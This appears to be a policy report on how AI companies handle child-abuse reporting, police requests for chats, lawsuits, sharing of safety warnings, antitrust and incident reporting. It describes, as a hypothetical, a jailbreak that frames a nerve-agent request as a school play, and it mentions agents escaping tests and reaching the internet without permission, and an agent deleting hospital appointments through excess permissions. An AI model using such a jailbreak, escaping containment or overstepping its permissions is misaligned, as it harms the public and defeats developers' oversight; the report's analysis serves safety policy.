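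Companies also often fail to say that an image is AI-generated. The CyberTipline form has had an option for this since October 2023, but by the end of 2025 companies had used it for only about 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's own staff had identified more than 158,000. The label matters to police because a detective who mistakes a generated image for a photograph may search for a child who doesn't exist. Mistaking a photograph for a generated image is worse, because a real child may go without help.

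### Testing without committing a crime

Developers need to know whether their image models can produce CSAM, but any test that shows a model can do so also creates CSAM. Longpre and colleagues warn that even submitting the evidence may be illegal, so a researcher who attaches an image to an ordinary bug report could be committing an offence. Google directs researchers in its bounty programme to a separate form for illegal content.

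New state laws have made safety testing legally riskier. By August 2025, 45 states had laws covering AI-generated or computer-edited abuse material, according to research cited in OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). OpenAI supports these laws and wants states to make clear that deliberate attempts to generate such material are also crimes, even when the model refuses. It also asks states for a safe harbour that covers good-faith detection, reporting, evidence preservation and safety testing. For tests of image models, it asks the US Justice Department for clear legal protection.

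OpenAI would benefit from that protection, but the request is still reasonable. At present a developer can scan its training data for known images, as Amazon did, but can't safely check whether the finished model can make new ones.

The UK government proposed a narrower solution in November 2025 that would let ministers authorise particular AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests. Advance permission gives testers more certainty than a safe harbour, which protects them only if the authorities later agree that they acted in good faith. But the proposal would not help a user who comes across the flaw by accident. The safest course for that user is to tell the authorities what happened without copying or forwarding the image.

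### How police get a user's conversations

For other crimes, police usually have to ask for the records they want. OpenAI (2026) describes four kinds of request in its policy for US authorities:

- A **preservation request** makes the company keep a copy of the data for 90 days, with the option of another 90. The company doesn't hand anything over yet.
- A **subpoena** or similar order can obtain account details, such as a name, email address and payment records.
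- A **search warrant** can obtain the conversations themselves, including uploaded files and the model's replies.
- An **emergency request** needs no court order, but someone must be in danger of death or serious injury, and the company decides whether to agree.

Suppose detectives in Ohio think a man used ChatGPT to plan an arson. They should send OpenAI a preservation request the same day, because he could delete the chats and OpenAI doesn't promise to keep them without a request. They could use a subpoena to confirm that the account is his, then ask a judge for a warrant for his chats from the weeks before the fire. OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses their data, so detectives who want secrecy may also need a court order forbidding OpenAI from telling him.

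The process is slower across borders. If the man lived in Germany, his account would be with OpenAI's Irish company. The German police would generally have to request the data through government channels under Irish law, although OpenAI says it may accept a foreign order directly in some cases. The chat could easily be deleted before the police obtain it.

The warrant requirement comes from US law as well as company policy. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and replies count as the contents of electronic communications, like emails. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carried out a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's location data from Google, and that the suspect hadn't given up his privacy just by using Google's service. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth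 Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) think this reasoning should help chatbot users too, but stress that the case was about location and that the Court has not ruled on chats.

### How often police ask

The companies publish counts of these requests. In the table, "X of Y" means that X of the Y requests a company received led to disclosure. For the first half of 2026, the table shows only the number received.

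| Company and period | Account details | Conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 43 of 57 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 146 of 224 | 62 of 75 | 1 of 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 received | 146 received | 28 received |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 0 |

Anthropic also received seven preservation requests. The table leaves out national security demands, which US companies may report only in broad ranges.

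Requests to OpenAI for conversations grew about elevenfold in a year and a half but are still rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the first half of 2026, the company sent NCMEC about 160 reports for every request it received from a government. Many investigators may not yet think to ask for chats, or may get them from the suspect's phone instead.

The emergency figures are harder to explain because OpenAI disclosed data in only one of ten cases in late 2025 and gave no reasons for the other nine. Some may not have been real emergencies, and in others OpenAI may have had nothing to disclose. An officer looking for a suicidal teenager would want to know why a request failed, because if it lacked detail, the officer could rewrite it in minutes.

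Police could also ask a company to search everyone's chats. In the first publicly known federal warrant to OpenAI, unsealed in Maine in 2025, investigators wanted the account behind a particular ChatGPT exchange. Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that used a similar one. A warrant for everyone who asked how a certain poison works would cover nurses, crime writers and worried parents. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account unambiguously. That should rule out such searches, but courts haven't settled whether they are legal.

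### When the chats become evidence

*United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) appears to be the first US case to decide whether a suspect's conversations with a public chatbot are privileged. Bradley Heppner, an executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to work out how he might defend himself. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents of these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were confidential legal material, partly because he had made them in order to talk to his lawyers.

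Judge Rakoff disagreed. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic had warned users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data to authorities. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have counted as his lawyers' agent if they had told him to use it.

Rakoff's reasoning about the privacy policy looks weaker after *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat sharing data with a company as giving up all privacy. But the two cases concern different rights, and Rakoff held that the claim of attorney-client privilege failed on the separate and sufficient ground that Claude is not a lawyer.

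Other judges have ruled on requests made directly to OpenAI. In June 2026 Richard Kim, another executive accused of fraud, tried to block a warrant for his ChatGPT records. The judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled (Lee's *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (2026)). She then let the warrant stand but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items. In a civil case the same month, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT logs because they were protected legal research (The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026)). A company that receives a demand for chats about a lawsuit may therefore not know whether a court will uphold the demand.

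### When there is no company to ask

Investigators got Heppner's documents by searching his home, not from Anthropic. Police would need the same kind of search if a suspect ran an open-weight model on a private computer. A preservation request or warrant sent to the developer would produce nothing, and records from the site that supplied the model could at most show that someone had downloaded it.

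The computer may still contain saved chats or images. In the Palisades Fire case in California, prosecutors are relying partly on ChatGPT images of a burning city that investigators found on the suspect's phone. In April, a judge refused to exclude all the evidence from the searches (Clough (2026), in *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images*). But a program that runs a model locally may never save the conversation, and the owner can delete or encrypt anything it saves.

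Police also need a reason to search the computer. A report from the company may provide one if the suspect used a hosted model, but if the model was private, the reason has to come from another source, such as a victim, a relative, an undercover officer or a service where the suspect shared the images.

### What investigators lack

NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to particular US states in 2025, an average of roughly 100 a day for each state. No police force has time to investigate every one, so officers depend on companies to make the serious cases easy to recognise.

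In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports to NCMEC lacked enough information to show where the offence happened. NCMEC named twelve companies for which this was true of more than half their reports, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies and X.AI. NCMEC says that Amazon AI Services, X.AI and the dating app Grindr had improved considerably by early 2026. It tells companies when their reports are consistently poor, so this feedback may have worked, though being named in public may also have helped.

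OpenAI says a usable report should identify the user, include the prompt as well as the image, state whether the image is AI-generated, and give the times and location. Companies should also send one report for each user or incident instead of one for each file, and include enough of a conversation to make its meaning clear. Many phones can share one internet address, so investigators may also need the port number to tell whose phone it was.

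Training and contacts are also uneven. NCMEC trains police in the United States and abroad and gives them case-management software in eight languages, but its expertise is in child exploitation. A detective with a fraud or arson case has to learn each AI company's request system separately. Gaps in the law can also hinder investigations. When Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests over AI-generated abuse images in February 2025, it said the lack of national laws had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

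Prosecutors also want promises they can enforce. In a foreword to OpenAI's proposals, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah welcomed the plan but wrote that any voluntary framework depends on how specific its commitments are and whether companies will be "held accountable against them".

### When the company is the suspect

On 14 October 2026, eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They represent Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to hurt themselves or others. A group of states had been investigating the company since at least June (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Florida sued that month and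 British Columbia in September.

The eight states rely on consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses to mislead or mistreat customers, so they can act without waiting for a special AI law. For example, if a state can prove that a company called its product safe while hiding known dangers, it doesn't need to show that a chatbot's mistake met California's definition of a critical safety incident. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

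OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuit by saying it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", but conceded that "no system can be perfect" (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). It pointed to parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average is a poor measure of use by the few who talk to it for hours, who are probably most at risk.

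The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on the same day (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). In September 2025, the FTC had already ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots and children (Axios, *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, 2025). The new demands are each more than 50 pages long and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the investigation cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency can use such demands to gather evidence before a lawsuit.

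OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). Later in October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

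### Helping an authority that may sue you

OpenAI is the industry co-chair of an AI task force run by the Attorney General Alliance, which brings together state attorneys general, police leaders and companies. The two attorneys general who lead the task force praised OpenAI's child-protection proposals in April. Six months later, eight other attorneys general sued the company. The FTC's chair also helps lead the White House task force that told developers to report incidents immediately. The FTC made its own demands that same month.

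This is not improper, but it affects what a sensible company will write down. For example, an engineer might find that an AI agent escaped from a test and that managers had ignored two earlier alerts. The ignored alerts would be the most useful part of the engineer's report, both for an agency trying to prevent another escape and for a lawyer trying to prove negligence. The company's lawyers might cut the report down to "staff investigated an alert and stopped the test", which is true, but other people would learn almost nothing from it.

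Staying silent is also risky for a company, because the FTC can demand the engineer's original notes, and concealing the alerts would look worse than admitting them. Lawsuits can also achieve what cooperation hasn't. In August, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A promise never to use what companies report against them could protect a company that knew about a danger and did nothing.

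The CyberTipline largely avoids this conflict because its reports are mainly about crimes by users, and a company loses little by describing a user's upload in detail. An incident report, however, describes the company's own mistake, so a reporting system modeled on the CyberTipline wouldn't make companies equally frank about their models unless the law also limited how authorities could use the reports.

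Ordinary police work could also suffer. OpenAI must answer a valid warrant from Iowa even while Iowa's attorney general is suing it. But it can choose whether to grant an emergency request or help a detective understand a confusing chat log, and its lawyers may now want to review both first.

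## Do developers warn one another?

Some developers warn one another, mostly in private. Since March 2025 six large US developers have had an agreement to share information about dangerous flaws, but they haven't published how often they use it. Technology companies also exchange warnings about child abuse, and they publish figures on these. A planned US centre for sharing AI security threats doesn't seem to have opened. Competition law, which companies often blame for their caution, is a much bigger obstacle to agreeing to slow down AI development than to telling a rival about a flaw.

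### Why one company's finding matters to the rest

Companies build their models in similar ways, so a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on others. Suppose a tester at Company A discovers that the company's model will explain how to make a nerve agent if the question is written as a school play. The company blocks the trick within a day but tells nobody. If the trick also works on five rival models, an attacker who discovers it later can use any of them, so the public is hardly any safer.

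Users can also move between services. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, she opened a second one, and she could have tried another company's chatbot. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the human rights effects of a scheme for sharing warnings, noted that offenders can move to smaller platforms, which may be less able to catch them.

Companies can't rely on governments to pass these warnings along, since even California's emergency office can't share one developer's report with another.

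### What exists now

| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | Running in late 2026? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Yes | A general description, no figures |
| Company threat reports | Anyone can read them | How banned users misused a model | Yes | No measure of what other companies did |
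| Lantern | 31 companies in 2025 | Signs of child sexual exploitation | Yes | Yearly counts |
| MITRE's AI incident sharing | Organisations that submit cases | Attacks on AI systems | Yes | Case studies, no measure of prevented attacks |
| CISA's AI playbook | The agency's partners | Security incidents and vulnerabilities | As voluntary guidance | None known |
| AI information-sharing centre | Not settled | AI security threats | Apparently not | None |

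The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that the AI industry supports. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named the six members in testimony to Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum spent about a year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could share, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers:

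- flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from)
- threats, such as the methods of a group trying to get unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously

The school-play trick would qualify. A chatbot that confuses milligrams with micrograms probably wouldn't, since nobody is exploiting the mistake and it harms one patient at a time.

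The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. That is plausible, but the Forum is describing its own work, and it doesn't say how many warnings members exchanged or give an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one. A commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement isn't public either.

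The agent incidents of 2026 would have been a good test of whether developers warn one another. OpenAI's staff noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet without permission, and an early warning could have led other developers to check their own test environments. It doesn't seem to be publicly known whether OpenAI sent one through the Forum.

A little more is known about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies. However, Just Security, a law and policy journal, uses distillation as its example of a threat that lacks a coordinated response. Both accounts could be right, since companies can share detection methods without planning a joint defence. Distillation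 costs developers money, so they have a stronger commercial reason to cooperate on it than on most safety problems.

### Warnings about child abuse

The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern in 2023. A company that finds abuse on its service uploads a "signal", such as a web address or the hash of an image. Other participants check the signal against their own services and decide for themselves whether to act.

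The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals for the year. About 96% were web addresses and hashes. Another 32,729 were keywords and prompts for generative AI, and only 6,941 were pieces of account information. The signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content.

In 2024, Lantern participants acted against 102,082 accounts and 135,077 web addresses, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. These figures are the best evidence that warnings between companies lead to action, but both fell by more than two-thirds in 2025, even though more companies were contributing regularly. A few unusually large batches of signals in 2024 could explain the drop, or the newer signals may have been less useful. The totals also don't show how many of the accounts the companies would have found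 anyway, or how many they closed by mistake.

A mistake can do more harm when companies share it. BSR warned that a signal loses context as it passes between companies and that a user could wrongly lose access to several services at once. Participants are supposed to investigate before acting. According to BSR, they also promise not to accept signals directly from governments, and they must disclose within 14 days any government attempt to access the database.

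No equivalent seems to exist for users who threaten violence, and copying Lantern would be difficult. Services can identify a known image by matching its hash, but they have no similar way to identify a threat. In the earlier example of a company looking for people planning attacks, the looser threshold produced about 1,000 mistaken referrals. If the company also sent those names to ten other services, and each closed the accounts without checking, 1,000 innocent people could lose access to all ten. A warning that said only "please review this account" would do less damage, but every recipient would need staff to do the review.

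### Public reports and government channels

Some companies publish threat reports on the people they ban. In October 2026, OpenAI described Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT, The Record reported. Small developers and journalists can read these reports, unlike messages sent through the Forum. But companies usually publish them after closing the accounts, and they have to leave out details that would help the campaigns' operators, who can also read the reports, avoid detection next time.

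MITRE's scheme doesn't name the victims of attacks and suits security teams, but its form is long and would probably put off anyone with an urgent warning. An outside researcher who finds a flaw in several models can use FLARE-AI to address one report to many recipients.

The US government has moved more slowly. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook that explains how its partners can share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, which protections apply, and what the agency will do with it (CISA, 2025). The playbook is voluntary, and there is no public record of how often anyone has followed it.

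In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Health care and other industries already have such centres, which members use to share security warnings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House's cyber office. The following February, an official at CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, still called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, had suggested in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that it would be quicker to use the centres that already exist. That would work for stolen passwords and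 hacked servers, but the centres' staff may have little experience with a model that deceives its monitors.

### What competition law forbids

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps it.

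A warning about a flaw should normally pass this test. If Company A tells Company B about the school-play trick, B can fix it, ignore it or release a new model the next day. The two companies compete as hard as before, and their customers get safer products. If A and B instead agree not to release new models before June, their customers have to wait, and neither company needs to hurry. That agreement restricts competition directly, although the delay may be wise.

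A good motive doesn't necessarily make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

A conversation between developers can turn from sharing a warning into agreeing to hold back. A company that says "This trick works on our model" is giving a warning. If it adds "We're delaying our launch until June to fix it", it also tells a rival its launch date, and if it says "we'll wait if you will", it is proposing an agreement to hold back. Companies can reduce the risk by sending warnings through a neutral body that removes launch dates, prices and customers' names.

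On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need evidence that the companies made commitments to each other. The suit may make companies more cautious about sharing flaws, even though it isn't about that. Winners of private antitrust suits can collect three times their losses, and Lawfare argues that even a perceived risk can stop companies from cooperating.

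### Do companies need an exemption?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Altman seems to be right about warnings of flaws, because Forum members have exchanged them without a waiver since 2025. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Amodei's case for a waiver is stronger for talks about how fast to develop new models.

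Officials were suspicious of the request. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted that companies asking for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions were sincere. In October the Trump administration called the effort "moat-digging", meaning that large companies were trying to keep smaller ones out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they sought as broad and intended for a coordinated slowdown, which goes far beyond a waiver for talks. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

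In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down or coordinate releases for safety reasons should get special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption and many wanted government guidance, but gives no tally. One expert feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete. Another pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. The question was about slowing down, so the answers are even better support for the view that existing law lets companies tell one another about flaws.

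The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them (CEI). The think tank ITIF complains in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that this removed "safety zones" that had reassured companies. The agencies were still working on new guidelines in July. Companies can ask the agencies to review a particular plan, but Just Security notes that this often takes months. That is far too slow for an urgent warning, though a company could get a sharing channel reviewed once and then use it for every warning.

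It is hard to measure how much cooperation this uncertainty has prevented. In a joint safety evaluation in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this evaluation and repeats a suggestion that antitrust worries may have kept unreleased models out. That is possible, but few companies would want to give a rival an unreleased model anyway.

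### Protection for sharing threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies exchange cyber threat information without antitrust liability. It would help developers warn one another about an attack that uses hidden text to steal data through an AI agent. It is less likely to cover a jailbreak that gets a model to give information about nerve agents, and it wouldn't cover a model giving wrong drug doses.

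But companies can't count on the Act lasting. Congress let it lapse in September 2025 and then turned to short-term fixes, according to FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026). A draft House bill from June 2026 would extend it through fiscal year 2035, but ArcaMax reports that political objections to the agency CISA have helped delay a long renewal. The Department of Homeland Security also closed a council in which companies could discuss threats with legal protection. The council's replacement lacks that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

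A bill introduced in July would create a separate antitrust exemption for AI. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) would let companies share information about threats such as theft, distillation and the weaponisation of American models by adversaries. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove in court that they qualified for the exemption. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. The bill is sensibly narrow, but its focus on adversaries means it might not cover an AI agent that escapes from a test by itself. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it. Earlier in 2026, senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but it doesn't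 appear to have become law.

### What privacy law allows

Warning another developer about a user nearly always involves sharing personal data, which describing a flaw rarely requires. The US Stored Communications Act generally stops companies that carry the public's messages from revealing their contents, but it gives them more freedom to share basic account records, such as an email address, with another company. If Pfefferkorn is right that prompts and replies count as contents, OpenAI could tell Google which address it had banned but normally couldn't show it the conversation that led to the ban. The Act's emergency exception covers disclosure to the government, not to a rival. Another exception lets a company disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, which might cover some attacks on its service.

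In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis for sharing personal data, must share no more than necessary, and faces extra limits on data about criminal offences. These rules protect people from secret blacklists. They also mean that a warning may contain too little information for the company receiving it to judge whether it is true.

### Reasons to share and reasons to stay silent

Suppose six companies each find ten serious flaws a year, and half of each company's flaws also affect any given rival. If everyone shares, each company sends ten warnings and receives fifty, about 25 of which apply to its own models. But a company that shares nothing still receives those 25, as long as the others keep sending them. Staying silent also prevents rivals from leaking its warnings or mentioning them to customers, and leaves no written warning for a lawyer to find later.

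An exchange can discourage this by requiring members to contribute. In 2025, 23 of Lantern's 31 companies met its criteria for active participation, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. But a strict rule would shut out small developers that rarely find anything, and they could benefit most from warnings.

Companies have the most reason to warn one another about flaws that could cause a catastrophe. Few customers leave a chatbot because it explains nerve agents, so a company gives up little by warning its rivals, and a disaster at one company would probably bring lawsuits and regulation for all of them. Companies have less reason to share fixes for everyday mistakes, because they compete on reliability. A developer that has worked out how to stop its model confusing units has a selling point and may prefer to keep the method to itself. Companies are therefore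 least likely to share warnings about the hazards that ordinary users meet most often.

### Who is left out

According to Just Security, no start-ups have joined the Forum, and neither has SpaceXAI. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. That would help SpaceXAI more than it would help a university that releases a small open-weight model or a pharmacy that runs one.

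Sharing a working jailbreak is risky because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and downloaded copies of open-weight models may stay vulnerable to it. But the compromise that Red Hat's engineers proposed could work here too. Outsiders would get a description of the weakness and a way to block it, but not the exact prompts. The public could benefit from a yearly count of warnings and fixes without seeing even those details.

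In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others formed the Open Secure AI Alliance and promised to build and share open tools (Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). Small developers could use the tools but would still need someone to tell them when a particular attack is under way.

### Talks on a joint safety body

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the companies had already been cooperating on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The companies tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

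The body would set rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Common reporting rules could make warnings much easier to compare, but nobody has said who would receive the reports or what would happen to a company that hid an incident.

The plan is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. An important difference is that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, and most brokers have to join by law. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and the companies then decided to go ahead without federal oversight.

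Some people in the industry fear that the AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The article adds that Meta and many open-source developers weren't expected to be part of the first evaluations. The standards could still apply to them if their models grew powerful enough, so they might have to follow rules that their largest competitors had written.

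The companies don't appear to have launched the body by early December. The six that signed the September accord with the White House did agree to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company will hire its own, and an auditor who finds a flaw at one may not be free to warn the other five.

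## What would make reports candid and lead to fixes?

Auditors, regulators and rivals can act only on what a company is willing to write down. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may explain what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff or prosecutor trying to prove the company was at fault wants the same facts.

Suppose an AI company is testing an agent that manages hospital appointments. In June the agent deletes 4,000 real appointments, and the hospital spends $2 million repairing the damage. The company discovers that the agent has had permission to delete records since March, that an engineer asked in April for the permission to be removed, and that a manager put this off until after the product launch. Other developers could perhaps learn most from the delay, but the hospital's lawyer would also use it to prove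 negligence.

### What a company could be promised

Lawmakers can offer several kinds of protection to a company that reports an incident. People call nearly all of them "safe harbour", but they differ in what everyone else gives up.

| Protection | What happens in the hospital case | What others give up |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The regulator keeps the report secret but can still fine the company | Other hospitals that use the agent may not hear about the danger |
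| Bar on use in enforcement | The regulator can't use the report as evidence, but can use logs and emails it obtains separately | Some cases against careless companies become harder to prove |
| Reduced penalties | The company pays a smaller fine because it reported promptly | Some of the deterrent |
| Immunity | The company pays no fine and, in the broadest version, the hospital can't sue | The deterrent, and perhaps the hospital's $2 million |

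Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. On a narrow reading, the company would face no extra liability for sending the report but would still be liable for the deleted appointments.

The more likely a company is to get caught, the less leniency it needs to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose the fine is $10 million and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out without a report. Staying silent then costs $2 million on average, so reporting saves money only if the regulator cuts the fine by more than 80%. If the chance of discovery is 60%, silence costs $6 million on average, and a cut of just over 40% is enough. Tripling the fine for concealed incidents has the same effect, because a 20% chance of a $30 million fine also costs $6 million on average. The regulator can therefore offer less leniency when the law also requires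 reports and somebody looks for the incidents that companies don't report.

California's penalties are too small to have much effect of this kind. Schwarcz and Wolff note in a LawAI post that SB 53 deliberately plays down liability and caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. A company that expects a $100 million lawsuit if the facts come out has little reason to worry about another $1 million.

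### How pilots came to report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began receiving the reports instead.

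A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic tells NASA what happened. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may phone the sender with questions. They return the part of the form that identifies the sender, alert the FAA and the industry to urgent dangers, and put anonymous versions of reports in a public database.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish the people who send them, unless a report describes an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the sender reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had no other violation in the previous five years.

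NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million since 1976. These figures show that people trust the scheme, but they are a poor guide to how often near misses happen. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise may just mean that more pilots want the waiver.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents but doesn't regulate airlines or punish anyone. The airline and the aircraft's maker help because they know the equipment, but the board alone decides on the cause. Congress has barred its conclusions from lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and can use many of the facts its investigators gathered, but they have to prove fault themselves. The board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but by its own count it has made more than 15,000 since 1967, and the recipients have adopted over 80% of them.

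### A closed system that failed

For about two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration let some medical device makers send it summaries of known problems instead of individual reports that the public could look up. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into this closed system since 2016. In 2016 companies publicly reported 84 injuries or deaths involving surgical staplers, which close cuts inside the body, while nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions went into the closed system, where surgeons choosing a stapler couldn't see them. The agency ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data.

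NASA publishes mistakes without identifying who made them, while the device programme kept the mistakes secret. California's incident reports could be more like the device programme's, because the public can't read them and the state can't share them with other developers.

### How far the comparison holds

AI shares several features with aviation. Near misses seem to be common, and a fault at one developer may well exist at others. Investigators may also have better evidence than a cockpit recorder provides, because a developer can keep every command an agent ran. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper that draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents and notes that incident data can help people test safeguards and set insurance premiums.

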